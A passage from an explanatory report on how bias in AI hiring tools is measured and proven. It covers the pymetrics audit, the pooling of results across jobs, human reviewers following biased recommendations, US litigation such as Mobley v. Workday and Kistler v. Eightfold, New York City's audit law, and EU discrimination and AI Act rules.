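Those positions received 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. (Two summaries, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, give these as percentages of applicants, but 31 per cent of Black applicants and 19 per cent of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.) The shares of applications are much larger than the shares of positions partly because a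 gap is easier to confirm where many people apply. If the predictors had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

More adverse impact appeared when race and sex were considered together. Less than 1 per cent of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because comparing more groups makes it more likely that one will happen to have an unusually high rate, which makes the others' rates look low.

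Nobody knows what caused the disparities. The games did not collect applicants' names or race. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that some of the behaviour the games record acts as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, and people who have been poor may treat risk differently. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they cannot say whether any of the disparities was unlawful. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

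The vendor's clean result was correct for all positions combined, so it did not exactly fail in real use. Its efforts to remove disparities in training are a better test, because they applied to each predictor. Gaps in 82 positions suggest that applicants for those jobs differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked its predictors.

### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each:

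| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against White applicants |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50, against Black applicants |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pymetrics data were less symmetrical. Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so nearly all the large gaps favored White applicants. These gaps disappeared from the total mainly because the many positions with small gaps diluted them.

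Pooling can also produce a racial gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the warehouse recommends 60 per cent of applicants of each race and the finance firm recommends 20 per cent. If 150 White applicants apply to the warehouse and 50 to the finance firm, 100 of the 200 are recommended. If 50 Black applicants apply to the warehouse and 150 to the finance firm, 60 of the 200 are recommended. The pooled ratio is 0.60, although each employer recommended both groups at the same rate.

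An auditor therefore has to look at each job separately, which leaves fewer people in each comparison. If a job attracts 50 applicants from each group and the predictor recommends 20 from one and 15 from the other, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, but chance could easily explain the difference. Bommasani and colleagues left out every position with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

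Pooling also hid a gap between women and men at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. (Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring.) Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0 per cent of women and 11.9 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, it shortlisted a slightly higher share of women than of men.

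This contrast arises partly because the equal figures describe hiring and the unequal ones describe shortlisting. The agency also doesn't systematically track what employers do with its shortlists, which makes the hiring figures less reliable.

The Barcelona records also show how quickly a result can go out of date. The gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to fix the problem. The share of candidates shortlisted also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which by itself would narrow a gap measured in percentage points. But assuming there were about as many women as men, the impact ratio rose too, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87.

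These problems also affect tests of human decision-makers. Kline and colleagues found no overall gap between men and women because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A firm's recruiters also change over time.

### One vendor and many employers

An applicant who tries several employers may hope that if one turns her down unfairly, another will not. This hope is less realistic if they all use the same vendor. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 per cent got no recommendation at all. The predictors turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent of the others, the figure would have been roughly

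0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation properly, with the actual rejection rate of each position, and found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce, however many positions people had applied to. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got no recommendation. That is only about 20 people, since hardly anyone applied so often.

This is partly because Pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so one poor performance counted in every application she made during that time. Also, 42 of the predictors served more than one employer, though few people were assessed by the same predictor twice.

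For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent invented applications to 108 large firms, not chosen for their use of AI. Some of these firms probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and similar personal details as one applicant, and found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of having one vendor assess everyone.

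The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally employable, which gave the firms little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent recruiters working independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates. To find out whether a shared vendor makes repeated rejection more common, researchers would need to follow real applicants through many firms with separate recruiters.

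Bommasani and colleagues could investigate whether the rejected applicants had simply applied for the wrong jobs. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 predictors, which nobody could do with 495 human recruiters. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that attracted similar applicants, an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the chance of getting no recommendation to less than 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

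When several employers use the same vendor to screen applicants, bias can be harder for an applicant to detect but easier for the vendor. An applicant rejected by several companies may reasonably conclude that several people judged her unsuitable. Each employer sees only its own applicants. The vendor holds millions of comparable decisions in one format, which is far better evidence than anyone has on a similar number of recruiters. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

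Language models could concentrate decisions even further, because competing vendors may rent the same model. *Monocultural Biases* reports correlated biases in hiring, which makes this a realistic concern, but there is no record of real decisions by language models on the scale of the pymetrics data.

### Applicants who do not state their race

In a paired test, the tester assigns the names, so she knows which group each application is supposed to represent. With real applications, she depends on what people disclose. Only 40 per cent of the pymetrics applicants stated their race, and 24 per cent of the Barcelona records lack the candidate's gender.

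Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they had to leave out positions where too few people answered. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. For example, a model might recommend 500 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 White applicants, a ratio of 0.83. If only 400 people in each group state their race, and the model recommended 180 of those Black applicants and 240 of those White applicants, the auditor will calculate a ratio of 0.75 and report adverse impact. With slightly different numbers, the auditor could instead miss real adverse impact.

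Auditors sometimes infer race from names and addresses, but Bommasani and colleagues had no names. Removing names is a common precaution against bias, but here it also ruled out this way of checking for it. Even auditors who have names may not be allowed to use them to infer race. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software exclude inferred data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, so people who don't state their race or sex are left out of the analysis.

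Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often missing demographic data changes the choice of training method. Using US census surveys, Tomar trained predictors of outcomes such as income, then chose the best of five training methods, most of them designed to reduce bias. Hiding some or all of the data on race and sex changed the choice in 37 per cent of comparisons, but repeating the whole procedure with complete data changed it in 54 per cent, because each repetition used a different random sample. The comparison is only mildly reassuring for an employer, because Tomar hid the data from the training methods but still used them to measure bias, which an employer with incomplete records can't do.

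Employers have just as much trouble with missing data when people make the decisions. But an outsider can test a recruiter's real decisions without anyone's personal data by sending invented applications to a real vacancy. She can do the same with an employer that screens applicants with a model, if the application form accepts invented people. With pymetrics, she would also have had to play the games, and it is unclear how anyone could play them as a member of another race.

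### When a person makes the final decision

Employers often present a model's output as advice to a recruiter, who can overrule it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how often people do. They gave 528 participants short job descriptions and five résumés at a time, with four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men, and the researchers had checked that their work histories were about equally good. They asked each participant to do this once without help and three times with recommendations presented as an AI's. The researchers had set the bias in these recommendations.

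Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. This happened whether the recommendations matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. According to HR Dive, people who saw the most biased recommendations made decisions only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Hiring experience made no difference. Taking an Implicit Association Test first made participants up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

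An employer that tested these people on their own would have found no racial bias, and would have missed the bias they showed when a biased model advised them. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to real recruiters, though. The participants had nothing at stake, and because the candidates were about equally qualified, following the recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter who can see that the model has passed over the best applicant has a reason to overrule it. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people reduce an AI's bias or add to it. In the one real case with comparable data, the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected little of the bias, if any.

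When a person and software share a decision, it is also harder to find where a bias came from. In Barcelona, an analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, and the platform allows searches by sex and age. The platform then returns a list of candidates by a method the vendor keeps secret, and the analyst picks from that list. Nobody records which terms and filters the analyst used or which candidates the platform left out, so Galdón-Clavell could measure the gaps but could not attribute them to the software, the staff or the candidates. Questioning the analyst might not help much, since she may not know how much the software influenced her.

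Employers could solve much of this problem by saving both the model's recommendation and the recruiter's decision. An auditor could then compare the gap between groups before and after the recruiter's involvement. Auditors can't make this comparison when one recruiter makes the whole decision in her head.

### Checking tests against real decisions

None of these studies compares a language model's test results with its later decisions about real applicants. A few large employers could make this comparison. Before using a model, each employer would run a paired test with its own instructions and record the gap it expected for every job. Then, for several months, it would save each real application, the model's score and the recruiter's decision. Applicants would tell an outside body their race and sex, and that body would keep the answers from the recruiters.

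The employer would also rerun the real applications with the names changed, without acting on the results. If the gaps matched those in the original test, invented applications would be a good substitute for real ones. If changing the names made little difference but the groups still fared very differently, something else in the applications would have to be the cause, either a proxy or a difference in qualifications.

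To distinguish between these, the employer could follow Bana's advice in the interview with Smith and let a random sample of applicants through the screen regardless of their scores. If, among those hired from the sample, Black employees did better work than White employees with the same scores, the model would be underrating Black applicants. This test requires a fair measure of good work and enough hires from the sample.

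Finally, recruiters would see the model's recommendation for a random half of the applications. If a racial gap appeared only in that half, the model's recommendations would have caused it. If the gap was just as large in the other half, the recruiters would have produced it on their own.

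## What courts and regulators accept as proof

Suppose a rejected applicant gets access to the model that screened her and the exact instructions the employer gave it. She resubmits her application 100 times under her own name, which suggests she is Black, and 100 times under a name that suggests she is White. The model selects her for an interview 50 times under her own name and 70 times under the other, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. To win in court, she must still show how this result supports a legal claim, and each kind of claim requires different proof.

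### When nobody intended the bias

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, forbids employers to reject people "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained this phrase by describing a test much like the applicant's paired test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

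The employer will answer that disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and that nobody at the firm intended to discriminate. It rented a popular model and told it to ignore race. Older cases give this defense mixed support. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer, and it lost even though it bore them no ill will. But that employer's policy explicitly distinguished by sex. A manager who is unaware of her own bias is a closer comparison. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that Title VII covers biased appraisals even when the supervisor acted on unthinking stereotypes, though not every court goes that far.

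The test result could be enough if judges treat the model like that supervisor, but if they treat it like a written exam, the applicant will have to claim disparate impact instead. No American appeals court appears to have decided which comparison is right. In the best-known case, against the software company Workday, the judge rejected the claim that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). She ruled before the plaintiffs had seen any of Workday's evidence, so the ruling provides little evidence of what a good paired test would achieve.

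Randomness in the model's answers also makes it harder to prove that the name caused a particular rejection. If the applicant gets 50 rejections in 100 tries under her own name and 30 under the other, the name accounts for about 20 of the 50, or 40 per cent. A civil court normally asks whether something is more likely than not, and 40 per cent falls short. Under Title VII, a complainant can still win by showing that race was a "motivating factor". If the employer then proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can order it to change its practice and pay her legal fees, but can't award her damages or the job. Age claims can't be won this way. The problem also disappears if the employer ran the model without randomness and the answer changes with the name every time.

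The applicant could also attack the employer's explanation. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a complainant who makes a basic case can require the employer to give a lawful reason, then try to show that the reason is a pretext. Decisions made by models are vulnerable to this challenge. In the janitor's case, a lender would have to explain why his income looked suspicious only when the application described him as Caucasian. Few plaintiffs have had such clear evidence against a loan officer. But showing that an explanation is false is not quite the same as showing that someone discriminated on purpose, and when a model made the decision, there may be nobody who lied.

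The employer's response to the result may matter more. An employer that keeps using the model after learning of the bias has at least chosen to tolerate it, though courts have often held that knowing about a disparity is different from wanting it.

### Naming the practice and counting its effects

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but the complainant generally has to identify the particular practice that did the harm. Since 1991, Title VII has let courts treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the complainant shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i)). A language model does not divide into separate rules, so an applicant can use this exception to challenge the model's recommendation as a whole, without finding the part of the model that penalises career gaps.

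A model can be easier to challenge in a class action than a group of human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. The Supreme Court did not let them proceed as a class, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion and the women could not show that the managers had used it in a common way. When one model screens applicants for every store, plaintiffs can argue that the model is the common practice.

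The complainant then needs statistics on that practice. An employer can't defend a disparity at the screening stage by showing that its overall hiring was balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of White candidates passed a written exam for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the White ones, and argued that this final result defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law protects the individuals whom the exam had excluded. The same reasoning would apply to a model that filters applications before a recruiter sees them, provided the employer kept a record of the model's recommendations.

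Paired tests are less useful for disparate impact claims. They show whether names affect a model's output, but disparate impact concerns the model's effect on actual applicants. A claim could therefore succeed against a model that ignores names but relies on other proxies for a protected trait.

### Justifications and alternatives

Employers traditionally use a validation study to justify an employment test that produces a disparity. The study checks whether people with higher scores do better work. The developer of a purpose-built predictor can usually produce figures on this because it trained the predictor on some measure of performance. An employer that told a rented language model to pick the best salespeople may have no such figures, and the missing evidence hurts the employer first because it bears the burden of proof at this stage.

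Courts may hold an interviewer's impression of an applicant's drive to a less strict standard than a model's score for the same quality. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims against managers' subjective judgements, but four justices wrote that employers need not always defend such judgements with formal validation studies.

In the last step, the complainant tries to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which is much easier when the decisions come from a model. Suppose an employer's model recommends 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 400 of 1,000 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The complainant's expert deletes the description of the company's culture from the instructions and runs the same applications again. The model now recommends 370 and 390, a ratio of 0.95. Karvonen and Marks found that such a description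 can change the gap between groups considerably, so this test is worth trying, and it costs little. But to count as an alternative, the new version must also serve the employer's purposes about as well, and the expert can't show that if nobody knows how the applicants chosen by either version would perform.

Employers searching for an alternative have to be careful about how they use race, because Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. The Court did allow employers to consider how to make a test fair to every group while designing it. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by comparing sets of instructions before it screens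 anyone than by changing them after seeing who passed.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring software and been rejected for all of them. The plaintiffs cite rejections that came within hours as a sign that software made the decision. Dayton's BIN 1340 also reports their argument that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. Workday denies that its tools consider protected characteristics and says its customers decide whom to reject.

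Mobley first had to show that he could sue a software vendor that was never going to employ him. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), federal district judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could not count as an employment agency but could count as an "employer" under the discrimination laws, because it could be acting as an agent of the employers that had handed it part of their screening. She added that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers could gut discrimination law.

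In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The central question was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could answer it, however much weight individual employers gave the system's recommendations. Applicants did not have to prove that they were qualified or likely to be hired because, as HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* explains, the harm lies in losing a fair chance to compete. This considerably helps people screened by a model, since few of them could show that they would otherwise have got the job.

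Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had ruled that way, HR Dive notes, but their rulings don't bind a court in California, and Judge Lin ruled against the company in March 2026. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta, where those rulings apply, would probably lose on the same facts. Age claims are also weaker because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the complainant gets no final chance to offer a less discriminatory alternative.

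### What the plaintiffs can obtain

The most revealing ruling for anyone interested in proof came on 29 May 2026, when a magistrate judge decided what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarise the order. (They are lawyers at a firm that advises employers.)

The plaintiffs suing Workday asked for the data from its bias tests. They didn't get it, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which brought the tests under attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs objected that Workday mentions its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

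The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers. Workday's standard contract lets it release a customer's data under a court order, but the judge found that Workday has no right to obtain the data on demand and so doesn't control it in the legal sense. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own workforce reports to the EEOC and the documents it prepared for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants, so these records may show what it knew about disparities. The EEOC now proposes to stop collecting this kind of record.

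Employers can also use privilege to protect a lawyer's study of their recruiters, so this part of the order isn't specific to AI. The split between vendor and customer is less common in ordinary hiring, where the firm that makes the decision generally holds the applications. The plaintiffs could partly get around the privilege if they were allowed to run the tools themselves, because Workday's privilege wouldn't cover tests that they ran.

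On 22 June Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss claims. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she let the claims under California law continue because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one plaintiff's claim that screening tools may infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. But she removed a new theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff, and a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them. The most recent ruling, listed under 6 July in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, denied the company an immediate appeal on the age claims.

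No court has yet considered whether the tools are biased. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. The three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

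Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end that way anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each employer before and after it enabled a feature. That would require applicants' ages, which one might estimate from graduation dates.

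The missing age data are still a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Workday wins the motion on the age group, the case would split into individual suits, and few rejected applicants could afford an expert to study a hiring model.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026, two other job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI on a claim that requires no proof of bias. The vendor's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. In the *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint*, they argue that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed to control companies that kept files on people's debts, habits and reputations.

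A consumer report is defined broadly as any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, among other things, if a business will use it to help decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. If Eightfold is such an agency, applicants have a right to see their reports and dispute errors. An employer would also have to give an applicant a copy of her report before rejecting her because of it.

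Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold adds information from social media and other online sources to what applicants submit, and that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. They cite 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of hiring scores, but the bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025.

Eightfold replies that it sells software, which employers use on information that applicants have provided. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company asked in April to have the case dismissed. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) covers its July brief, in which Eightfold denies that it compiles files from outside sources or sells reports. Much may depend on whether that denial is accurate, because a program that only compares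 a résumé with a job advertisement looks more like an employer's calculator than a credit bureau.

The claim appeals to plaintiffs because, according to the National Law Review, they need to show only that Eightfold produced such reports without following the required procedures. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation. A win would be of limited use for detecting bias, though. An applicant who learns that she scored 2.1 knows that a model was involved and can correct a wrong date in her employment history, but she still doesn't know what anyone else scored. Lawyers could gather scores from several hundred applicants and compare them by race, but mostly people with a grievance would send in their scores.

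### The federal retreat and the states

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to end the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC then told its offices to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general responded on 17 September with joint guidance, in which they maintained that the doctrine is lawful and said they would enforce it.

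Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it, so applicants like Mobley can still sue. But they lose the help of an agency that can investigate without a complaint and demand records that a private person would struggle to get.

Supporters of the retreat argue that the doctrine pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. A company that must defend every statistical gap may find it cheaper to hire by quota, and groups can differ in qualifications for reasons unrelated to the employer. The four-fifths rule adds to this temptation by giving managers a number to aim at. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern in *Ricci*, suggesting that the doctrine might conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

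Defenders of proof based on effects argue that an employer with a good reason for its practice can usually keep it, even if the gap in outcomes between groups is large. Their case is stronger for models than for people, because a recruiter's e-mails may reveal a motive, but a model has no motive, so its effects may be the only proof available.

The effect of the federal retreat from disparate impact on AI therefore depends on whether disparate treatment requires intent, which is unsettled. If a decision that changes with a candidate's name counts as disparate treatment, the government can pursue many biased models without using disparate impact, including models that favour Black or female candidates, as several recent ones do. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a disparate treatment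 claim. If intent remains necessary, hardly anyone will be able to bring such a claim over a model, whichever group it disfavours. In either case, federal enforcement would not cover bias through proxies.

Some states have taken the opposite approach. California's rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that wants to use its tests in its defence may have to disclose them, which would make it harder to claim privilege as Workday did. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence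 to discrimination claims.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed it the next year, before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump issued another executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law and suggested that the law might force models to give false answers.

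### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit's statistics before using the tool, and must tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The published ratio would be correct, but it would not reflect the disparity in interviews.

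The law sets no minimum ratio, so no result counts as a failure. It also leaves out age and disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley originally sued. And it applies only to tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers initially decide for themselves whether their tools do.

Reviews of compliance have been discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since an employer with nothing posted may have no tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among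 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Mills reports that the city has since begun investigating on its own initiative and issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

An employer with a bad audit result has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits may make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

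### The burden of proof in Europe

European law is more favourable to someone with our applicant's evidence, because direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not have covered her leave, and the European Court of Justice held that her claim did not depend on proving that the employer was at fault. Evidence that a decision reliably changes with a name suggesting ethnic origin should therefore be a strong basis for a claim.

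Under the Racial Equality Directive and its counterparts for other characteristics, a complainant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements by criteria that its staff could not understand, and women earned 6.85 per cent less than men on average. The Court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, a difference in averages over a fairly large number of employees is enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The company's managers had designed that system, but the argument also fits a language model well, because an employer that can't explain its model's choices would struggle to prove that they weren't discriminatory.

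The first facts can be hard for a complainant to obtain. Under *Meister*, rejected candidates have no right to data about the others, but an employer's refusal to disclose anything may help establish a presumption of discrimination. Data protection law goes further when the decision is automated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a system used their data. It suggested that explaining how far a change in the data would have changed the result might be enough. If courts applied that to names or postcodes, the company would in effect have to run part of a paired test for the complainant.

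This right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means, including automated scores that someone else relies on heavily. An employer whose recruiters actually consider each application would not owe the same explanation, so an applicant rejected by a recruiter may learn less about why than one rejected by an automated system.

### Contextual equality and conditional demographic disparity

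Wachter and colleagues describe the European approach as "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case who should be compared with whom, how large a disadvantage has to be, and whether the employer's reason justifies it. In different cases they have asked whether a rule affects "considerably more" women than men, or a "far greater" number, without setting a number. Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is worth keeping and that software can't reproduce it. It also means that a formula can't choose the fairness measure, even if the mathematical conflict between error rates and predictive value is set aside.

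They propose one standard statistic as a starting point for the judge. Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the people who were refused with its share of those who were accepted. For women,

DD = (women among the refused ÷ all refused) − (women among the accepted ÷ all accepted)

A positive figure means that women are over-represented among the refusals. Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) makes the same comparison separately within groups of people who share some legitimate characteristic. Amazon, which added the measure to its tools for software developers, combines the results into one figure by weighting each group by its size:

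CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) ÷ n

where n₁ is the number of people in the first group, n₂ the number in the second, and n the total.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for junior jobs and 400 for senior jobs. Women make up a quarter of the applicants for the junior jobs and three-quarters of the applicants for the senior jobs.

| Grade | Accepted | Women among them | Refused | Women among them | DD in points |
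|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 200 | 45 (22.5%) | 200 | 55 (27.5%) | 5 |
| Senior | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 20 |
| Both together | 300 | 105 (35%) | 500 | 295 (59%) | 24 |

The two grades are the same size, so

CDD = (400 × 5 + 400 × 20) ÷ 800 = 12.5

About half of the overall 24-point disparity arises because women applied more often for the grade with fewer places. This does not explain the remaining 12.5 points, most of which come from the senior grade. Pooled figures would have hidden both the effect of where women applied and the concentration of the remaining disparity in the senior grade.

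Someone still has to decide whether adjusting for grade is legitimate. If the employer's website steers women away from the junior jobs, adjusting for grade will hide part of the discrimination. A company that could freely choose which characteristics to adjust for would probably find a combination that made its disparity disappear. Wachter and colleagues sensibly leave this choice to the courts, but this means two companies' CDD figures may not be comparable.

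The size of the group also affects the figure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a small ethnic minority, and the employer refuses all 20 while accepting 490 of the other 980. The minority makes up 3.9 per cent of the refused and none of the accepted, so the disparity is only 3.9 points, even though the impact ratio is zero. A judge who saw only the disparity might think little was wrong, so it should be reported with the selection rates.

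### The AI Act and sensitive data

Auditors need to know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not in the same way on sex or age. European auditors may therefore be legally barred from collecting the statistics expected under discrimination law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly resolves this. It classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine the training and test data for bias. Article 10(5) allows developers to process sensitive data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the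 bias.

As adopted, the Act applied these requirements to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would also extend the permission to use sensitive data, covering operators and systems that aren't high-risk. This extension could matter more than the delay, because employers that rent a general-purpose model are often better placed to find the bias than the developer, who doesn't know their instructions or applicants.

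The EU AI Act applies only to AI systems, so an employer can't use Article 10(5) to collect data on applicants' ethnicity and check its recruiters for bias, even if it wants to compare their decisions with an AI model's.

### Recruiters and models before the same court

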